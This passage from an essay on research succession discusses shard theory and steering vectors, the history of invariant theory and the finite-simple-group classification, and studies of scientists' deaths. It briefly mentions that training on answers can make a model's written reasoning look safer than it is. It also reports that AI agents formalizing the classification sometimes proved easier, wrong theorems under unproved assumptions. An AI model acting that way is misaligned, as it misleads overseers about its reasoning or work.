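They then looked inside the network. About halfway through, it represents the maze in 128 grids of numbers, called channels. In 11 of these, high values marked the position of the cheese. To check this, the researchers replaced the 11 channels with values from other mazes. The mouse's most likely move at the junction changed in 40% of cases when the other maze had the cheese in a different place, compared with 11% when the cheese was in the same place.

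Next they set one number in one channel to a high value, out of 32,768 numbers at that point in the network. The mouse often ignored the real cheese and went to the place the number represented. Changing all 11 channels steered the mouse slightly better, and moving the real cheese steered it better still, so the network must have had other ways of tracking cheese that the researchers had not found.

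They could also weaken the goal without choosing a new destination. They ran the network on the same maze with and without cheese and took the difference:

cheese vector = activations with cheese − activations without cheese

Activations are the numbers a network computes as it processes an input. Subtracting this vector made the mouse much less likely to go to the cheese. The researchers made a vector for the top right corner in the same way, and adding it drew the mouse there more often. Both vectors kept their effects when used together. But adding the cheese vector did not make the mouse seek cheese more, and subtracting the corner vector did not make it avoid the corner. The researchers had not expected the vectors to work in only one direction.

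The experiment is good evidence that this network had more than one goal. It is weaker evidence for shard theory in particular, because the way the network was trained made two goals likely. One person predicted that the mouse would generally head for the corner but go to any cheese nearby, simply because that seemed the simplest algorithm. (This person had talked to the team and may have known some of the results.)

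Aristizabal (2024), in *Exploring Shard-like Behavior*, studied the same network in mazes without walls. Cheese strongly affected the mouse's moves only when it was close, as the theory would suggest. He had expected the network's later layers to lose information about distant cheese, but they did not. In the middle of an empty maze, the mouse had no clear preference for the corner, so even the corner goal was less simple than it first looked.

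### From shards to steering

In the summer of 2022, Udell was already writing about shard theory at MATS as part of Team Shard, but the official mentor was John Wentworth. Turner became a mentor that winter, just as he was moving from theory to experiments, so he seems never to have led a MATS cohort whose main task was to develop the theory.

In January 2023, after seeing the cheese vector work in only a few mazes, Turner gave a 60% chance that the technique would be a big deal for language models. His first cohort soon applied the idea to them. They subtracted a model's activations on the word "Hate" from those on "Love" and added the difference to its activations as it wrote, which made the text more positive. Other researchers had already published a related method and coined the name "steering vector", but Turner's team helped popularize the technique, and dozens of papers followed.

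| MATS cohort | Question | What the fellows did |
|---|---|---|
| Winter 2022–23 | Can researchers change a network's goals without retraining it? | Edited activations in the maze network and a language model |
| Winter 2023–24 | Can they find hidden behaviours without knowing what to look for? | Searched for small changes early in a model that have large effects later |
| Summer 2024 | Can training confine an ability to one part of a network? | Let chosen training data change only chosen parts |
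| Winter 2024–25 | Can developers remove dangerous knowledge permanently? | Suppressed it, then trained a new model to imitate the result |
| Summer 2025 | Can checking only a model's answers distort its written reasoning? | Showed that the reasoning can come to look safer than it is |

The summer 2024 method is connected to shard theory, since someone who thinks separate parts of a network drive different behaviours might well want to control where those parts form. But a researcher can use any of these methods without believing the theory.

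At least 12 people, and probably more, had worked with Turner at MATS by summer 2025. In Turner and Cloud's *Team Shard*, a call for summer 2026 applicants, each mentor offered every fellow a weekly meeting of about 45 minutes. MATS's *Team Shard* page later promised more than two hours of individual meetings a week, about twice what MATS fellows usually get.

Turner has also trained another mentor, Alex Cloud, who was his fellow in summer 2024 and began mentoring beside him in the next round. Cloud learned quickly, but like Harwood at Dovetail he already had a doctorate, and he had worked on reinforcement learning at two companies. One new mentor from 12 known trainees is about 8%, close to the 7.5% in the worked example. However, Cloud works on training methods and interpretability, so he is a successor in Turner's later research and not in shard theory.

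This shows why the replacement number is a limited guide to how an agenda is doing. Its third factor, the share of trainees who stay on the agenda, assumes that trainees start on it. After changing subject, a mentor can teach for years and produce other mentors without adding anyone to the original agenda.

### How far work on the theory fell

Turner and Pope published most of the theory on LessWrong, an online forum. The forum's *Shard Theory* page lists 24 posts from 2022, 20 from 2023, six from 2024 and three from 2025. All but one of the 2023 posts appeared by mid-June. Some of the later posts are barely about the theory, including one on the summer 2024 training method and an advertisement for Turner's stream.

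The page lists 54 posts, but LessWrong counted 72 on the subject in August 2026. Even if all 18 missing posts had appeared since the start of 2024, the rate since then would have been about ten a year, compared with 22 a year in 2022 and 2023. The decline is therefore real, at least on the forum where most of the discussion took place. Activation engineering, the subject that includes steering vectors, had 102 posts.

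A few good papers could matter more than many posts, but Turner's stream does not seem to have produced any on the theory since the maze paper. MATS's page for the stream still invites "theory-minded" fellows to help formalise shard theory and describes the time as ripe. The qualifications it lists are experience with machine learning projects and strong programming skills. They do not include the mathematics that formalising a theory would require, so the page may attract few people who could do it.

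### Why Turner changed subject

In October 2024 Turner gave three reasons for switching to experiments at the end of 2022. AI was advancing quickly and he wanted to have a concrete effect. He was tired of arguing on LessWrong. Andrew Critch, another alignment researcher, had also persuaded him that such arguments achieved little. As Turner remembered it, Critch advised him to do something other people could not, wait for them to ask how he had done it, and tell them about shard theory.

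In another discussion, Turner wrote that he had more to say about the theory but had burned out before getting past the basics. Some people told him that everyone already knew the theory, but it seemed to him that they did not understand it. He also felt that further theory mattered less until he had confirmed that real systems form several context-dependent shards.

These are recollections, but they fit the timing of his move. Pope does not appear to have published a similar account. AXRP (2023) introduced him that June as one of the leading researchers behind the theory, just before posts about it became rare. Turner's former fellows have not explained the change either. On Turner and Cloud's recruitment page, several praise the research skills and confidence they gained, but none mentions the theory.

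### Was the theory too loose to test?

Critics complained most about vagueness. One argued that shard theory mostly restated many machine learning researchers' assumption that networks are collections of rules of thumb. Aristizabal found that nobody had precisely defined a shard in terms of a network's parts. Without such a definition, researchers cannot say how many shards a network has, or what result would show that it has none.

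One reader objected to the claim about genes on the grounds that political attitudes are partly inherited. The reply was that genes can affect how a brain learns without specifying what it will value, and that mathematical ability is probably inherited in a similar way. This is plausible, but it means evidence of inheritance alone cannot refute the claim.

Turner answered the first criticism by saying that people who talk about rules of thumb usually have shallow ones in mind. Shard theory is about how simple influences combine during training until they amount to intelligence. He also pointed to the maze, where the team had looked for several goals and found them. But he accepted part of the complaint, and wished he had called the idea a "frame" instead of a theory and set out his claims one by one to make them easier to criticise. He still considered it broadly correct and thought a formal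 version was possible.

Another critic thought that most of the theory's true claims already existed in neuroscience, and that its new vocabulary hid this. If so, the vocabulary may also have kept some potential mentors away, because neuroscientists who knew the older work would have struggled to recognise the subject as theirs. Shard theory had no equivalent of Murfet, an established academic who came from outside and stayed.

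### Absorbed, rejected or replaced

Part of the theory survives in other work. Its vocabulary spread widely among alignment researchers. Turner wrote that he would not have tried the maze project without the theory, and that project led him to steering vectors. But other groups reached similar steering methods independently, so the success of those methods is only weak evidence that the theory is true.

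There is little sign that anyone in charge rejected shard theory. Soares criticized it in 2022, but he did not control Turner's budget. The Long-Term Future Fund partly paid for Turner's work on the maze project, MATS supported two of his fellows, and Turner took a job at Google DeepMind in 2023. He lost much more faith in arguing for the theory than in the theory itself.

Turner most likely changed subject because he found questions he could make faster progress on. Language models had become the most important AI systems, and he admitted that it was less obvious what their shards would be than in a maze-solving network or a person. Steering vectors worked on language models within months. Being easier to answer does not make these questions more important, and Turner never claimed that they settled how values form.

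Turner had turned his attention to other subjects, and his fellows followed him. A shortage of applicants was probably not the main constraint. At least 11 people wrote LessWrong posts about the theory in 2022, and although some were critics, others wanted to extend it. Udell, who had written the overview, became a coauthor of the team's 2023 paper on steering language models. Turner was also able to teach a more formal version, since his doctoral thesis contained 281 theorems. He was willing in principle and kept a place open for anyone who wanted to try.

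## Two cases from mathematics: invariant theory and finite simple groups

Turner left shard theory and his students followed him. In the 1890s David Hilbert, one of Germany's leading mathematicians, left invariant theory in much the same way. Invariant theory is the study of expressions that don't change when their variables are transformed. Many accounts date the subject's end to Hilbert's work on it. Historians have had more than a century to debate why it declined and whether it ended at all.

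### From the discriminant to Hilbert's theorem

School algebra contains one invariant, the discriminant b² − 4ac of the quadratic ax² + bx + c. Replacing x by x + h changes the coefficients to

a′ = a, b′ = b + 2ah, c′ = ah² + bh + c

but leaves the discriminant alone:

b′² − 4a′c′ = b² + 4abh + 4a²h² − 4a²h² − 4abh − 4ac = b² − 4ac

For example, x² + 5x + 6 has discriminant 25 − 24 = 1. Replacing x by x + 1 gives x² + 7x + 12, with discriminant 49 − 48 = 1. The shift moves both roots by the same amount, and the discriminant depends only on the coefficient of x² and the distance between the roots.

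Nineteenth-century mathematicians studied expressions with higher powers and more variables, and allowed more general transformations. Adding and multiplying invariants produces endlessly many more, so they looked for a basic list from which all the others follow. In two variables, the list for quadratics contains only the discriminant, while degree four needs two basic invariants and degree five needs four. Arthur Cayley, one of the founders of the theory, believed that some lists were infinite. In 1868 Paul Gordan proved that the list is always finite for two variables and gave a method for calculating it. With three or more variables, the calculations became enormous.

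In 1890 Hilbert proved that the list is finite for any number of variables, without calculating a single one. He first showed that among all the invariants there are finitely many, i₁ to iₘ, such that every other invariant i has the form

i = f₁i₁ + … + fₘiₘ

The f's are polynomials but may not be invariants. Hilbert turned them into invariants, while keeping the equation true, with a procedure of Cayley's that works like averaging over all the allowed transformations. The new f's have lower degree than i, so repeating the argument on them eventually expresses i using only i₁ to iₘ.

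In the familiar account, this theorem settled the main problem and left nothing important to do. Hilbert showed in 1893 how to find the list in principle, then turned to number theory. On this account, the subject deserved to decline, because its question had been answered and the more abstract algebra that grew out of Hilbert's methods was better.

### Fisher's study of the specialists

The sociologist Charles Fisher disputed this account in *The Death of a Mathematical Theory* (1966) and published a study of the people involved, *The Last Invariant Theorists*, in 1967. He thought that scientists usually attribute a theory's success or failure to its content, and that they notice the importance of training successors only when their own speciality is growing, declining or under attack.

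Fisher argued that complaints about invariant theory, such as that it was unimportant or too computational, were positions in a dispute between groups of mathematicians. An outsider who judges the theory by those standards is only taking a side. According to Fisher, such a dispute ends in practice when one of the groups disappears. He did not claim that class, religion or nationality determines what mathematicians prove.

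He also doubted that a decisive theorem has to end a subject. Hilbert and his students had hoped to prove that mathematics is consistent and complete. Kurt Gödel proved that they could not, but Hilbert and others kept working in mathematical logic because many other questions remained.

For evidence, Fisher compiled a collective biography of specialists in Britain, the United States and Germany, using obituaries, college histories, lists of doctorates and catalogues of scientific papers.

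Britain had some of the theory's founders but hardly any system for training researchers. Its universities began introducing the PhD only in 1917. Cayley practised law for 14 years before he became a professor at Cambridge in 1863, and few students came to his lectures because the ambitious ones were preparing for examinations with private coaches. George Salmon, whose textbooks spread the subject, moved to a chair of divinity. Percy MacMahon was an artillery officer who taught at a military academy. Alfred Young did important work, but he spent much of his career as a country clergyman, with little chance of finding doctoral students.

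In the United States, James Joseph Sylvester taught a group of research students at Johns Hopkins University from 1876 to 1883, then returned to England. Many of them went on to teach at colleges where they had little time for research. Fabian Franklin, one of the most talented, eventually became a newspaper editor. Leonard Dickson of the University of Chicago had many doctoral students and published a book on invariants in 1914. But Swetz notes in *Mathematical Treasure* that Dickson is best known for a history of number theory, published from 1919 to 1923. His students could easily end up in a field other than invariant theory.

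German universities trained researchers, but Gordan supervised very few. His best-known student, Emmy Noether, calculated more than 300 forms for her 1907 dissertation and later helped found abstract algebra. Hilbert supervised dozens of doctorates, mostly outside invariant theory.

A university chair did little to protect the speciality either. Fisher observed that a new physics professor will probably work on problems similar to their predecessor's, while successive mathematics professors often have radically different interests. A mathematical speciality can therefore disappear from a university even though the post still exists.

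Fisher's explanation is most convincing for Britain and the United States, where training was weak before Hilbert published his theorem. It is less convincing for Germany, where students had plenty of potential supervisors and may have avoided invariants because Hilbert had made the subject look finished. If so, the shortage of successors was partly due to students' judgment that the subject was less worth pursuing. Lack of money was probably not the main cause, since several leading specialists held permanent professorships.

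### Doubts about the death, and a revival

In the title of her article *The One-Hundredth Anniversary of the Death of Invariant Theory?*, the historian Karen Parshall (1990) questioned whether the field had died. Mathematicians kept writing about it after Hilbert's theorem of 1890. Edwin Elliott published a textbook in 1895, John Grace and Alfred Young published another in 1903, and Dickson's followed in 1914.

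Hilbert settled the cases that had occupied most of the earlier specialists, but the familiar account exaggerates how complete the answer was in 1890. In 1900 he asked whether a more general finiteness result was true. Masayoshi Nagata disproved it in the late 1950s by finding a set of transformations whose invariants have no finite basic list.

The theory's beginnings also show that a subject can grow without teaching. According to Parshall's *A Convergence of Paths* (2025), Cayley, Sylvester and the French mathematician Charles Hermite each reached the subject by a different route in the early 1850s, then made rapid progress through intense exchanges with one another. None of them had a mentor in invariant theory, because the subject did not exist yet. But peers can start a subject this way without ensuring that anyone will continue it after they die, which was Fisher's concern.

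Invariant theory was already returning in a new form when Fisher wrote about its death. David Mumford's *Geometric Invariant Theory* (1965) used Hilbert's ideas to construct spaces whose points each represent a geometric object, such as a curve. Fisher discussed the theory's contemporary uses in his 1966 article. Explicit calculation also came back. *About the cover*, a short piece on invariants from the American Mathematical Society, cites Vladimir Popov's *Constructive invariant theory* (1981), which appeared in a volume on Young tableaux. Young invented these diagrams of numbered boxes for his work on invariants, and they are now a standard tool in algebra.

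Mathematicians could recover a great deal from books and papers after the original specialists had gone. This took work, and in the 1980s some wrote new expositions so that readers could follow the nineteenth-century calculations. They also returned for their own reasons. Mumford, for example, wanted to solve problems in geometry, not to complete Cayley's tables. Such a revival preserves the ideas that later researchers find useful, which may not be the ones the founders cared about most.

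Revival can also be very slow. Mumford's book came seventy-five years after Hilbert's theorem, far longer than most of MIRI's researchers expected to have before human-level AI. An alignment agenda that is revived after several decades may come back too late to be useful.

### What the classification lists

The classification of finite simple groups is a better test than invariant theory of whether good work attracts successors, because hardly any mathematician doubts its importance, while the merit of invariant theory was disputed.

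A group is a collection of transformations in which any two can be combined to give another and each can be undone. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) gives the example of a cube, which has 24 rotations that leave it looking the same. Finite groups break down into simple groups, roughly as whole numbers break down into primes. The cube's group of rotations breaks down into simple groups of sizes 2, 2, 2 and 3. The group of 60 rotations of an icosahedron, a solid with 20 triangular faces, does not break down. It is the smallest simple group whose size is not prime.

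By the classification theorem, every finite simple group is one of the following:

- a cyclic group of prime size, such as the five rotations of a regular pentagon
- an alternating group, made up of half the ways to rearrange five or more objects
- a member of one of 16 infinite families "of Lie type", many of them groups of matrices
- one of 26 exceptions, called sporadic groups, the largest of which has about 8 × 10⁵³ elements.

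The difficult part was proving that the list is complete. Mathematicians assumed that some simple group was missing and considered the smallest such group, so that every smaller simple group was on the list. In 1963 Walter Feit and John Thompson proved that the missing group must have an even number of elements. It therefore contains an involution, a transformation that has no effect when done twice. The elements that give the same result whether they come before or after the involution form a smaller group, which breaks down into simple groups already on the list. Mathematicians then used those groups to show that the supposedly missing group was on the list too.

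There were so many cases that the proof took about 100 mathematicians and filled roughly 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles.

### The gap after 1983

Daniel Gorenstein, who had planned much of the work, prematurely announced in 1983 that the classification was complete. One large case, the "quasithin" groups, depended on a long manuscript that Geoffrey Mason had neither finished nor published. Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith closed the gap in 2004 with a 1,221-page proof. Koichiro Harada and Ronald Solomon later filled in another omitted case, as Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) mention in their history of the proof in *FormaTheoria*.

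For two decades, mathematicians who used the theorem relied on experts' confidence in an incomplete proof. In *Big mathematics*, the historians Remmert and Waldecker (2026) are studying the classification as a collaboration between generations, including the roles of trust and consensus and the effect of Cold War research policies. Trusting experts in this way is reasonable while they are active and can repair what they have missed. It would have been much riskier if everyone able to finish the quasithin case had retired by 1990.

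Mason's manuscript resembles Soares's unpublished solution to the tiling problem, since outsiders could not check either of them.

### A second proof that others could learn

Gorenstein and Richard Lyons had started planning a replacement before the announcement. Solomon recalls in his 2018 progress report, *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups*, that in 1981 the two agreed to write a series of volumes containing the whole proof, apart from a short, clearly specified list of background results. The existing proof was scattered over hundreds of articles, some of which cited articles that had never been published. Solomon joined in the spring of 1982, and Richard Foote and Gernot Stroth soon agreed to write specific parts.

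| Date | Progress on the second proof |
|---|---|
| August 1992 | Gorenstein dies |
| 1994–2005 | Volumes 1 to 6 appear |
| 2005–2018 | No new volumes |
| 2018 | Volume 7 appears, and Solomon hopes to finish all twelve by 2023 |
| 2023 | Volume 10 appears |

The later volumes came out fairly quickly, four of them in about five years. In *The Classification of the Finite Simple Groups, Number 10*, Capdeboscq, Lyons and Solomon (2023) finished identifying a class of groups that includes 11 of the 26 sporadic ones. The publisher describes volumes 9 and 10 as the first unified treatment of this class and lists graduate students among the intended readers.

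One of the remaining cases, e(G) = 3, is particularly hard. Aschbacher handled an older version of it in the 1980s, but the second proof divides the cases differently, so his argument needs extending. In 2018 Solomon thought that finishing by 2023 depended mostly on this case. Lyons and Solomon were still publishing work on it in 2025.

Lyons, Solomon and Aschbacher were all born in the 1940s, and most of the people who have written the second proof were already experts when it began. Inna Capdeboscq is the only coauthor of a volume who joined later. She and Chris Parker have also worked on the e(G) = 3 case. In about forty years the series has gained one author and lost one, Gorenstein, so under the branching model described earlier, the group has barely replaced itself.

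Solomon does not explain why so few people joined. A likely reason is that the classification looked finished, and a doctoral student who spends five years on a new proof of an accepted theorem takes a large risk for little recognition. Doubt about the theorem's importance was evidently not the reason, and the older specialists could mentor, since most of them had university posts. The group theorists' success may therefore have discouraged potential successors. MIRI's theorists had a different problem, as they lost their employer because its leaders expected too little from their research.

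Younger mathematicians were more willing to work on smaller, self-contained problems that came out of the project. Solomon names eight people who studied one such problem, about how certain groups are built from smaller ones. The second proof uses their results to identify many of the groups of Lie type. People can therefore help complete a large project without becoming successors to its leaders.

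### The computer-checked proof

In 2026 AI sped up the work of formalizing the first proof. Nie and colleagues used an AI system that worked from the original literature to produce more than 994,000 lines of Lean, a language for writing mathematics so that a computer can check every step. The work took about seven months and covers several early parts of the classification. An earlier team had taken six years to formalize Feit and Thompson's theorem alone. But in early September one of the researchers, Yuan Zhou, said that a full formal proof was still very far away, according to 韩 (2026), in *AI写下近百万行代码，挑战核验规模庞大的数学证明工程*.

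Less than two months later, on 26 October, the company Axiom released the first complete computer-checked proof of the classification. Its engineers and mathematicians had directed dozens of AI agents for 24 days. The proof is 43.1 million lines of Lean, about 1.2 million of which came from the project of Nie and colleagues. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues report in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* that the proof follows the first-generation argument and draws on 715 papers and books.

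Axiom found 34 noteworthy places where the agents had to depart from the published argument, besides many small slips. The most serious departure concerned the unbalanced group theorem. Under the general definition in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* (Cook, 2026), a simple group whose number of elements is not prime is "unbalanced" if the elements commuting with some involution contain a normal subgroup (the kind along which a group breaks down) with an odd number of elements greater than one. The theorem lists the groups for which this can happen.

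In a proof published in 1986, John Walter assumed that a certain operation, applied to any group in a particular family, leads to another group in the same family. The agents found a counterexample, the group PSL₂(49), from which the operation leads to PSL₂(7), a group outside the family. The theorem is true, but one of its published proofs had contained a false step for forty years.

Axiom consulted Lyons and Solomon. A theory Solomon published in 1976 suggested another route, and the agents used it to prove a new result that filled the gap, as 机器之心's *数十agent，24天挑战数学界巨型工程，还揪出40年前漏洞* (2026) describes. Axiom could have borrowed a proof from the newer literature, but it would then have had to formalise many more results, according to 虎嗅网's *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* (2026).

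This episode is good evidence that living experts are useful even when almost everything they know is in print. Solomon's theory had been available for fifty years, but someone had to see that it was relevant. The episode is weaker evidence that the experts were indispensable. After the proof was complete, Axiom's mathematicians found a shorter proof by the older methods that does not need the new result. AI agents with more time might have found one of these proofs unaided.

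Lyons and Solomon could also help because they had never stopped working on the subject. The second proof is unfinished after four decades, but because of it, a few people who remembered how the first one worked stayed active.

### What readers can recover

The classification no longer depends on anyone's memory. If all the remaining experts retired, a mathematician could still trace any part of the theorem back to the results it relies on, and a computer could recheck each step. Papers alone were less secure, as Walter's error and the quasithin gap show.

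It would be hard to learn the subject from the Lean code, which has nearly 3,000 lines for each page of the original. Reading it at one line a second without sleeping would take about 500 days. Ten days before Axiom's release, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026), in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, welcomed the idea of a large, coordinated effort to formalise mathematics, but warned that doing it badly would probably cause lasting damage. A student who wants to understand why the classification is true still has good reason to read the second proof. AI systems that can repair such a proof can probably explain much of it too, which would reduce the need for human mentors to pass on settled mathematics.

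Unsettled subjects benefit much less. Axiom's agents worked towards a precise statement that mathematicians had agreed on decades earlier, but they sometimes added an unproved assumption and then proved something easier than what Axiom needed. Lean accepted those proofs because they were correct, but people noticed that the theorems were the wrong ones and deleted tens of thousands of lines that depended on them.

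Researchers in agent foundations often have no agreed statement to check a proof against. A proof checker cannot show, for example, which of Eisenstat's definitions of an almost perfect condensation is best. Anyone could now have AI formalise MIRI's 2013 papers on the Löbian obstacle, and the theorems would probably pass, but a newcomer could not learn from the code why Demski gave up that approach.

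## When senior scientists are lost suddenly: deaths and expulsions

MIRI's leaders closed the agent foundations team because they doubted the research, and Turner left shard theory for questions he could answer sooner. When an agenda declines after a departure like these, the loss of the mentor may have caused the decline, or the work may have had poor prospects anyway. But a biologist's heart attack has nothing to do with whether the biologist's field is promising, so if coauthors and students then do worse than similar people who lost nobody, the loss itself is the likely cause. Economists have made this comparison for the early deaths of eminent scientists and for the Nazi government's expulsion of professors from German universities.

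### Outsiders enter after a death

Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019), in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, studied 452 eminent life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active in research. They died at a median age of 61, about half after a long illness and 41% suddenly. The title refers to the physicist Max Planck's remark that a new scientific truth wins because its opponents eventually die.

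The economists needed to define each scientist's subject without relying on who knew or cited whom. They took every paper the scientist had led in the last five years of life and used an algorithm from PubMed, a database of medical research, to find other papers on the same topic. The algorithm compares titles, abstracts and keywords. Each group of related papers counted as a subfield. For example, the biologist Ira Herskowitz, who died in 2003, led 12 papers in his last five years and so had 12 subfields. The algorithm found 72 papers related to his paper about how yeast forms spores.

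This produced 3,076 subfields that had lost a leading scientist. For comparison, the economists built 31,142 subfields around papers by 5,809 eminent scientists who were still alive. Each comparison paper came from the same journal and year as a dead scientist's paper and had a similar number of authors and citations. The two scientists were at most five years apart in age. Activity in the two groups of subfields followed similar paths until the death.

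After the scientist's death, former coauthors wrote 20.7% fewer papers a year in the subfield, relative to the comparison group, while everyone else wrote 8.6% more. Neither figure includes the dead scientist's own papers. Total output rose by an estimated 5.2%, but the estimate is compatible with anything from no change to a rise of about 11%. Grants from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, followed the same pattern. Awards linked to the coauthors' papers fell by 23%, and awards linked to other people's papers rose by 12%.

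The additional papers were disproportionately important ones, at least by citations.

| Citation rank among papers of the same year | Change in number of papers by people who were not coauthors |
|---|---|
| Bottom quarter | −3% |
| Second quarter | +1% |
| Third quarter | +3% |
| 75th to 95th percentile | +13% |
| 95th to 99th percentile | +26% |
| Top 1% | +38% |

The first three changes are too small to distinguish from zero.

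Most of this growth came from people who had published little or nothing in the subfield before, not from the dead scientist's established rivals. The newcomers worked on the subfield's central questions but brought ideas from elsewhere. The number of papers that cited no earlier work from the subfield rose by 14%, while the number that cited such work did not increase.

The reason these people had stayed away is less clear. Only three of the 452 scientists had sat on an NIH grant panel in their last five years, and only three had edited a journal, so few could have blocked newcomers directly. Growth was larger after the deaths of the more highly cited scientists (13%, against 4% for the rest). Azoulay and colleagues conclude that outsiders had been reluctant to challenge a dominant figure. Fewer outsiders entered subfields where researchers formed a close-knit group or where the dead scientist's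 coauthors sat on grant panels, but these are only correlations, and many of the differences are not statistically significant.

The growth of a subfield after a scientist's death may not have benefited science as a whole, because the newcomers did not publish more in total. Their new papers replaced work they would have done on other subjects. The subfields that grew most were also ones where the scientist had been losing momentum before dying. Some of the benefit may therefore have come from ending a period of decline, and the death of a scientist at their peak might have been a greater loss to the subfield.

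### What coauthors lose

Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang (2008) followed people instead of research topics in an earlier study, *Superstar Extinction*. They traced 5,267 coauthors of 112 eminent life scientists who had died suddenly at age 67 or younger. They matched 5,064 of these coauthors with scientists who had similar career lengths, publication records and histories of collaboration, but whose eminent collaborators were still alive.

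The economists weighted each paper by how often researchers cited its journal. By this measure, the coauthors' output fell by 8.2% relative to their matches. Some of that was work they would have done with the dead scientist, but their output without that person also fell by 5.3%. The decline took three or four years to become clear, and the coauthors' output did not recover.

Coauthors who had worked on the most similar topics lost about another 11%. Those at the scientist's university lost no more than those elsewhere, and having a collaborator well connected to the NIH made no significant difference. This suggests that losing the scientist's ideas hurt coauthors more than losing any help with grants, although the study could not rule out other kinds of influence, such as favours from journal editors.

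About 8% of the coauthors had trained under the scientist who died, and they did not lose significantly more than the others. This is only weak evidence that losing a mentor does a newcomer no special harm, because the estimate is imprecise and the sample included only former trainees who had posts at American medical schools and were at least five years into their careers. It therefore left out any student who gave up research after a supervisor's death. The loss was also larger for younger coauthors, and was close to zero for people more than 25 years past their degree.

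### The students of expelled professors

The Nazi expulsions offer a more direct test of what happens to students. In April 1933 a new law removed Jewish and "politically unreliable" people from the German civil service, to which most professors belonged. By the end of 1934, German universities had lost 41 of their 224 mathematics professors, or 18%. Göttingen lost 10 of 17, while 15 of the 33 departments lost nobody. Hilbert, whose theorem had transformed invariant theory, replied "There is really none any more" when the Nazi education minister asked him in 1934 how mathematics was doing at Göttingen.

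The government chose whom to expel by ancestry and politics, not research quality. On average, the expelled mathematicians had about four times as many citations as those who stayed. Most left Germany at once, so they could hardly keep supervising their students, even unofficially. Universities took years to fill the empty posts, partly because the states did not want to pay a new professor's salary while still paying the old one's pension.

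In *Quality Matters*, Waldinger (2010) followed 690 people who earned doctorates in mathematics from German universities between 1923 and 1938. He measured a department's quality by average citations to its professors' papers from before the expulsions. By this measure, quality fell in departments that lost their best researchers and rose in those that lost professors with fewer citations than their colleagues. He then compared changes in students' outcomes across these departments and the ones that lost nobody.

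The table shows the effect of raising a department's quality by one standard deviation, which is roughly a typical difference between departments.

| Outcome | All students | Effect of one standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Published the dissertation in a top journal | 24% | 13 percentage points |
| Became a full professor | 19% | 10 percentage points |
| Wrote at least one paper that others cited | 30% | 16 percentage points |
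| Lifetime citations | 11 | 6.3 |

These effects are large. Other disruptions to students' lives under Nazi rule are the main alternative explanation, but most Nazi policies applied to every university, including those that lost no professors. Discrimination against Jewish students is unlikely to explain the results either, since they stayed the same when Waldinger left those students out.

The figure for full professors matters most for succession because professors can train the next generation. If the quality of an average student's department fell by one standard deviation, the student's chance of becoming a professor would drop from 19% to about 9%. If the share of trainees who become mentors fell by a similar proportion, the replacement number in the worked example would drop from 1.2 to about 0.6. The example assumed that when one mentor leaves, the remaining mentors' trainees do as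 well as before. Waldinger's results suggest that they may do worse, in which case each departure would do more damage.

However, Waldinger measured the quality of whole departments, so his estimates are not the effect of losing one's own supervisor. According to a Times Higher Education news report on the research, *A lesson from history* (2010), the careers of students of highly cited professors suffered most.

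### Colleagues and departments

Established scientists depended much less on colleagues in their own department. *Peer Effects in Science* (Waldinger, 2009) covers every physicist, chemist and mathematician teaching at a German university from 1925 to 1938. Scientists whose departments lost many good colleagues did not become measurably less productive than those whose departments lost none, even when Waldinger counted only colleagues in the same speciality.

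Losing a coauthor of average quality did reduce a scientist's output, by about 13% in physics and 16.5% in chemistry, if the two had published together in the previous four years. Mathematicians wrote joint papers too rarely for Waldinger to test this effect in their field. This limits the comparison with alignment theory, which resembles mathematics more than chemistry, though theorists such as Demski, Eisenstat and Garrabrant do often work together.

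In another version of *Peer Effects in Science*, Waldinger suggests that students and professors differed because professors already belonged to networks outside their university, while young researchers did not and so relied much more on their department. A newcomer whose only contact with agent foundations is one mentor is in a similar position to the students.

The expulsions nevertheless did lasting damage to departments. Waldinger (2016), in *Bombs, Brains, and Science*, compared them with wartime bombing, which destroyed physical capital. Losing 10% of its human capital reduced a department's scientific output by 0.2 standard deviations in the short run, and the reduction persisted. Losing 10% of its physical capital reduced output by 0.05 standard deviations, and the effect did not last. Dismissals of star scientists did much more damage than other dismissals because stars attract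 other successful scientists.

This is compatible with the finding about colleagues, because the professors who stayed could go on publishing as before while their department struggled to recruit anyone as good as the people it had lost. A funder who looked only at the remaining researchers' output in the first few years would have missed most of the damage. In alignment, the reunion of the former MIRI researchers at Resolution may have avoided some of this loss, since Gillen and Hänni joined the same team.

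### How a field can gain while its trainees lose

A field can grow after losing a senior scientist even if that scientist's students and coauthors suffer, because it also includes people who never worked with the scientist. In the 2019 study, coauthors had written only about 11% of the papers in an average subfield, so a fairly small increase in everyone else's output was enough to outweigh a steep fall in theirs.

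Let s be the coauthors' share of the papers. If the percentages from that study hold for any value of s, then

net change = s × (−20.7%) + (1 − s) × 8.6%

| Coauthors' share of papers | Net change in output |
|---|---|
| 11% | +5% |
| 29% | 0% |
| 50% | −6% |
| 90% | −18% |

The first row agrees with the 5.2% that Azoulay and colleagues measured. The field shrinks when the share is above about 29%. Small alignment agendas are probably near the bottom of the table. In the learning-theoretic agenda, for example, Kosoy's collaborators and former trainees have written most of the work that isn't her own. The table leaves out the leading scientist's own papers. These matter little in a subfield with dozens of authors, but Kosoy's own work is a large part of her agenda.

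The percentages would probably differ in alignment. The authors warn against applying their results to fields where people collaborate differently, such as pure mathematics, where teams are very small in a way seldom seen in the life sciences. They also suggest that fields where people work alone or in small groups might change direction more easily. If so, outsiders could find it easier to enter a theoretical agenda than a medical subfield, but only if enough of them want to.

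### What outsiders need

The life sciences had many potential newcomers. American medical schools employed more than 200,000 faculty members in 2015, and many of the people who entered a subfield after a death were already established in a neighbouring one. They knew how to run a laboratory and obtain a grant, and did not need years of training. The nearest equivalents for Kosoy's agenda are university learning theorists, who could follow her proofs but mostly have no reason to care about alignment.

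Some outsiders must also have been waiting to enter the field, and if a dominant scientist had discouraged them, that scientist's death removed the obstacle. There is little sign of outsiders waiting to enter agent foundations. Demski offered to teach without pay, and Kosoy repeatedly advertised for people to work with her. When a mentor is already inviting people and few are ready to come, the mentor's departure is unlikely to bring many more. Some people may stay away because they dislike the founder's approach, but they would be hard to count.

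Newcomers to a medical subfield could find its main questions and results in published papers. Outsiders could bring new methods to agent foundations too, but they would first have to work out what the existing results are, because much of MIRI's research is private and condensation's definitions are still unsettled.

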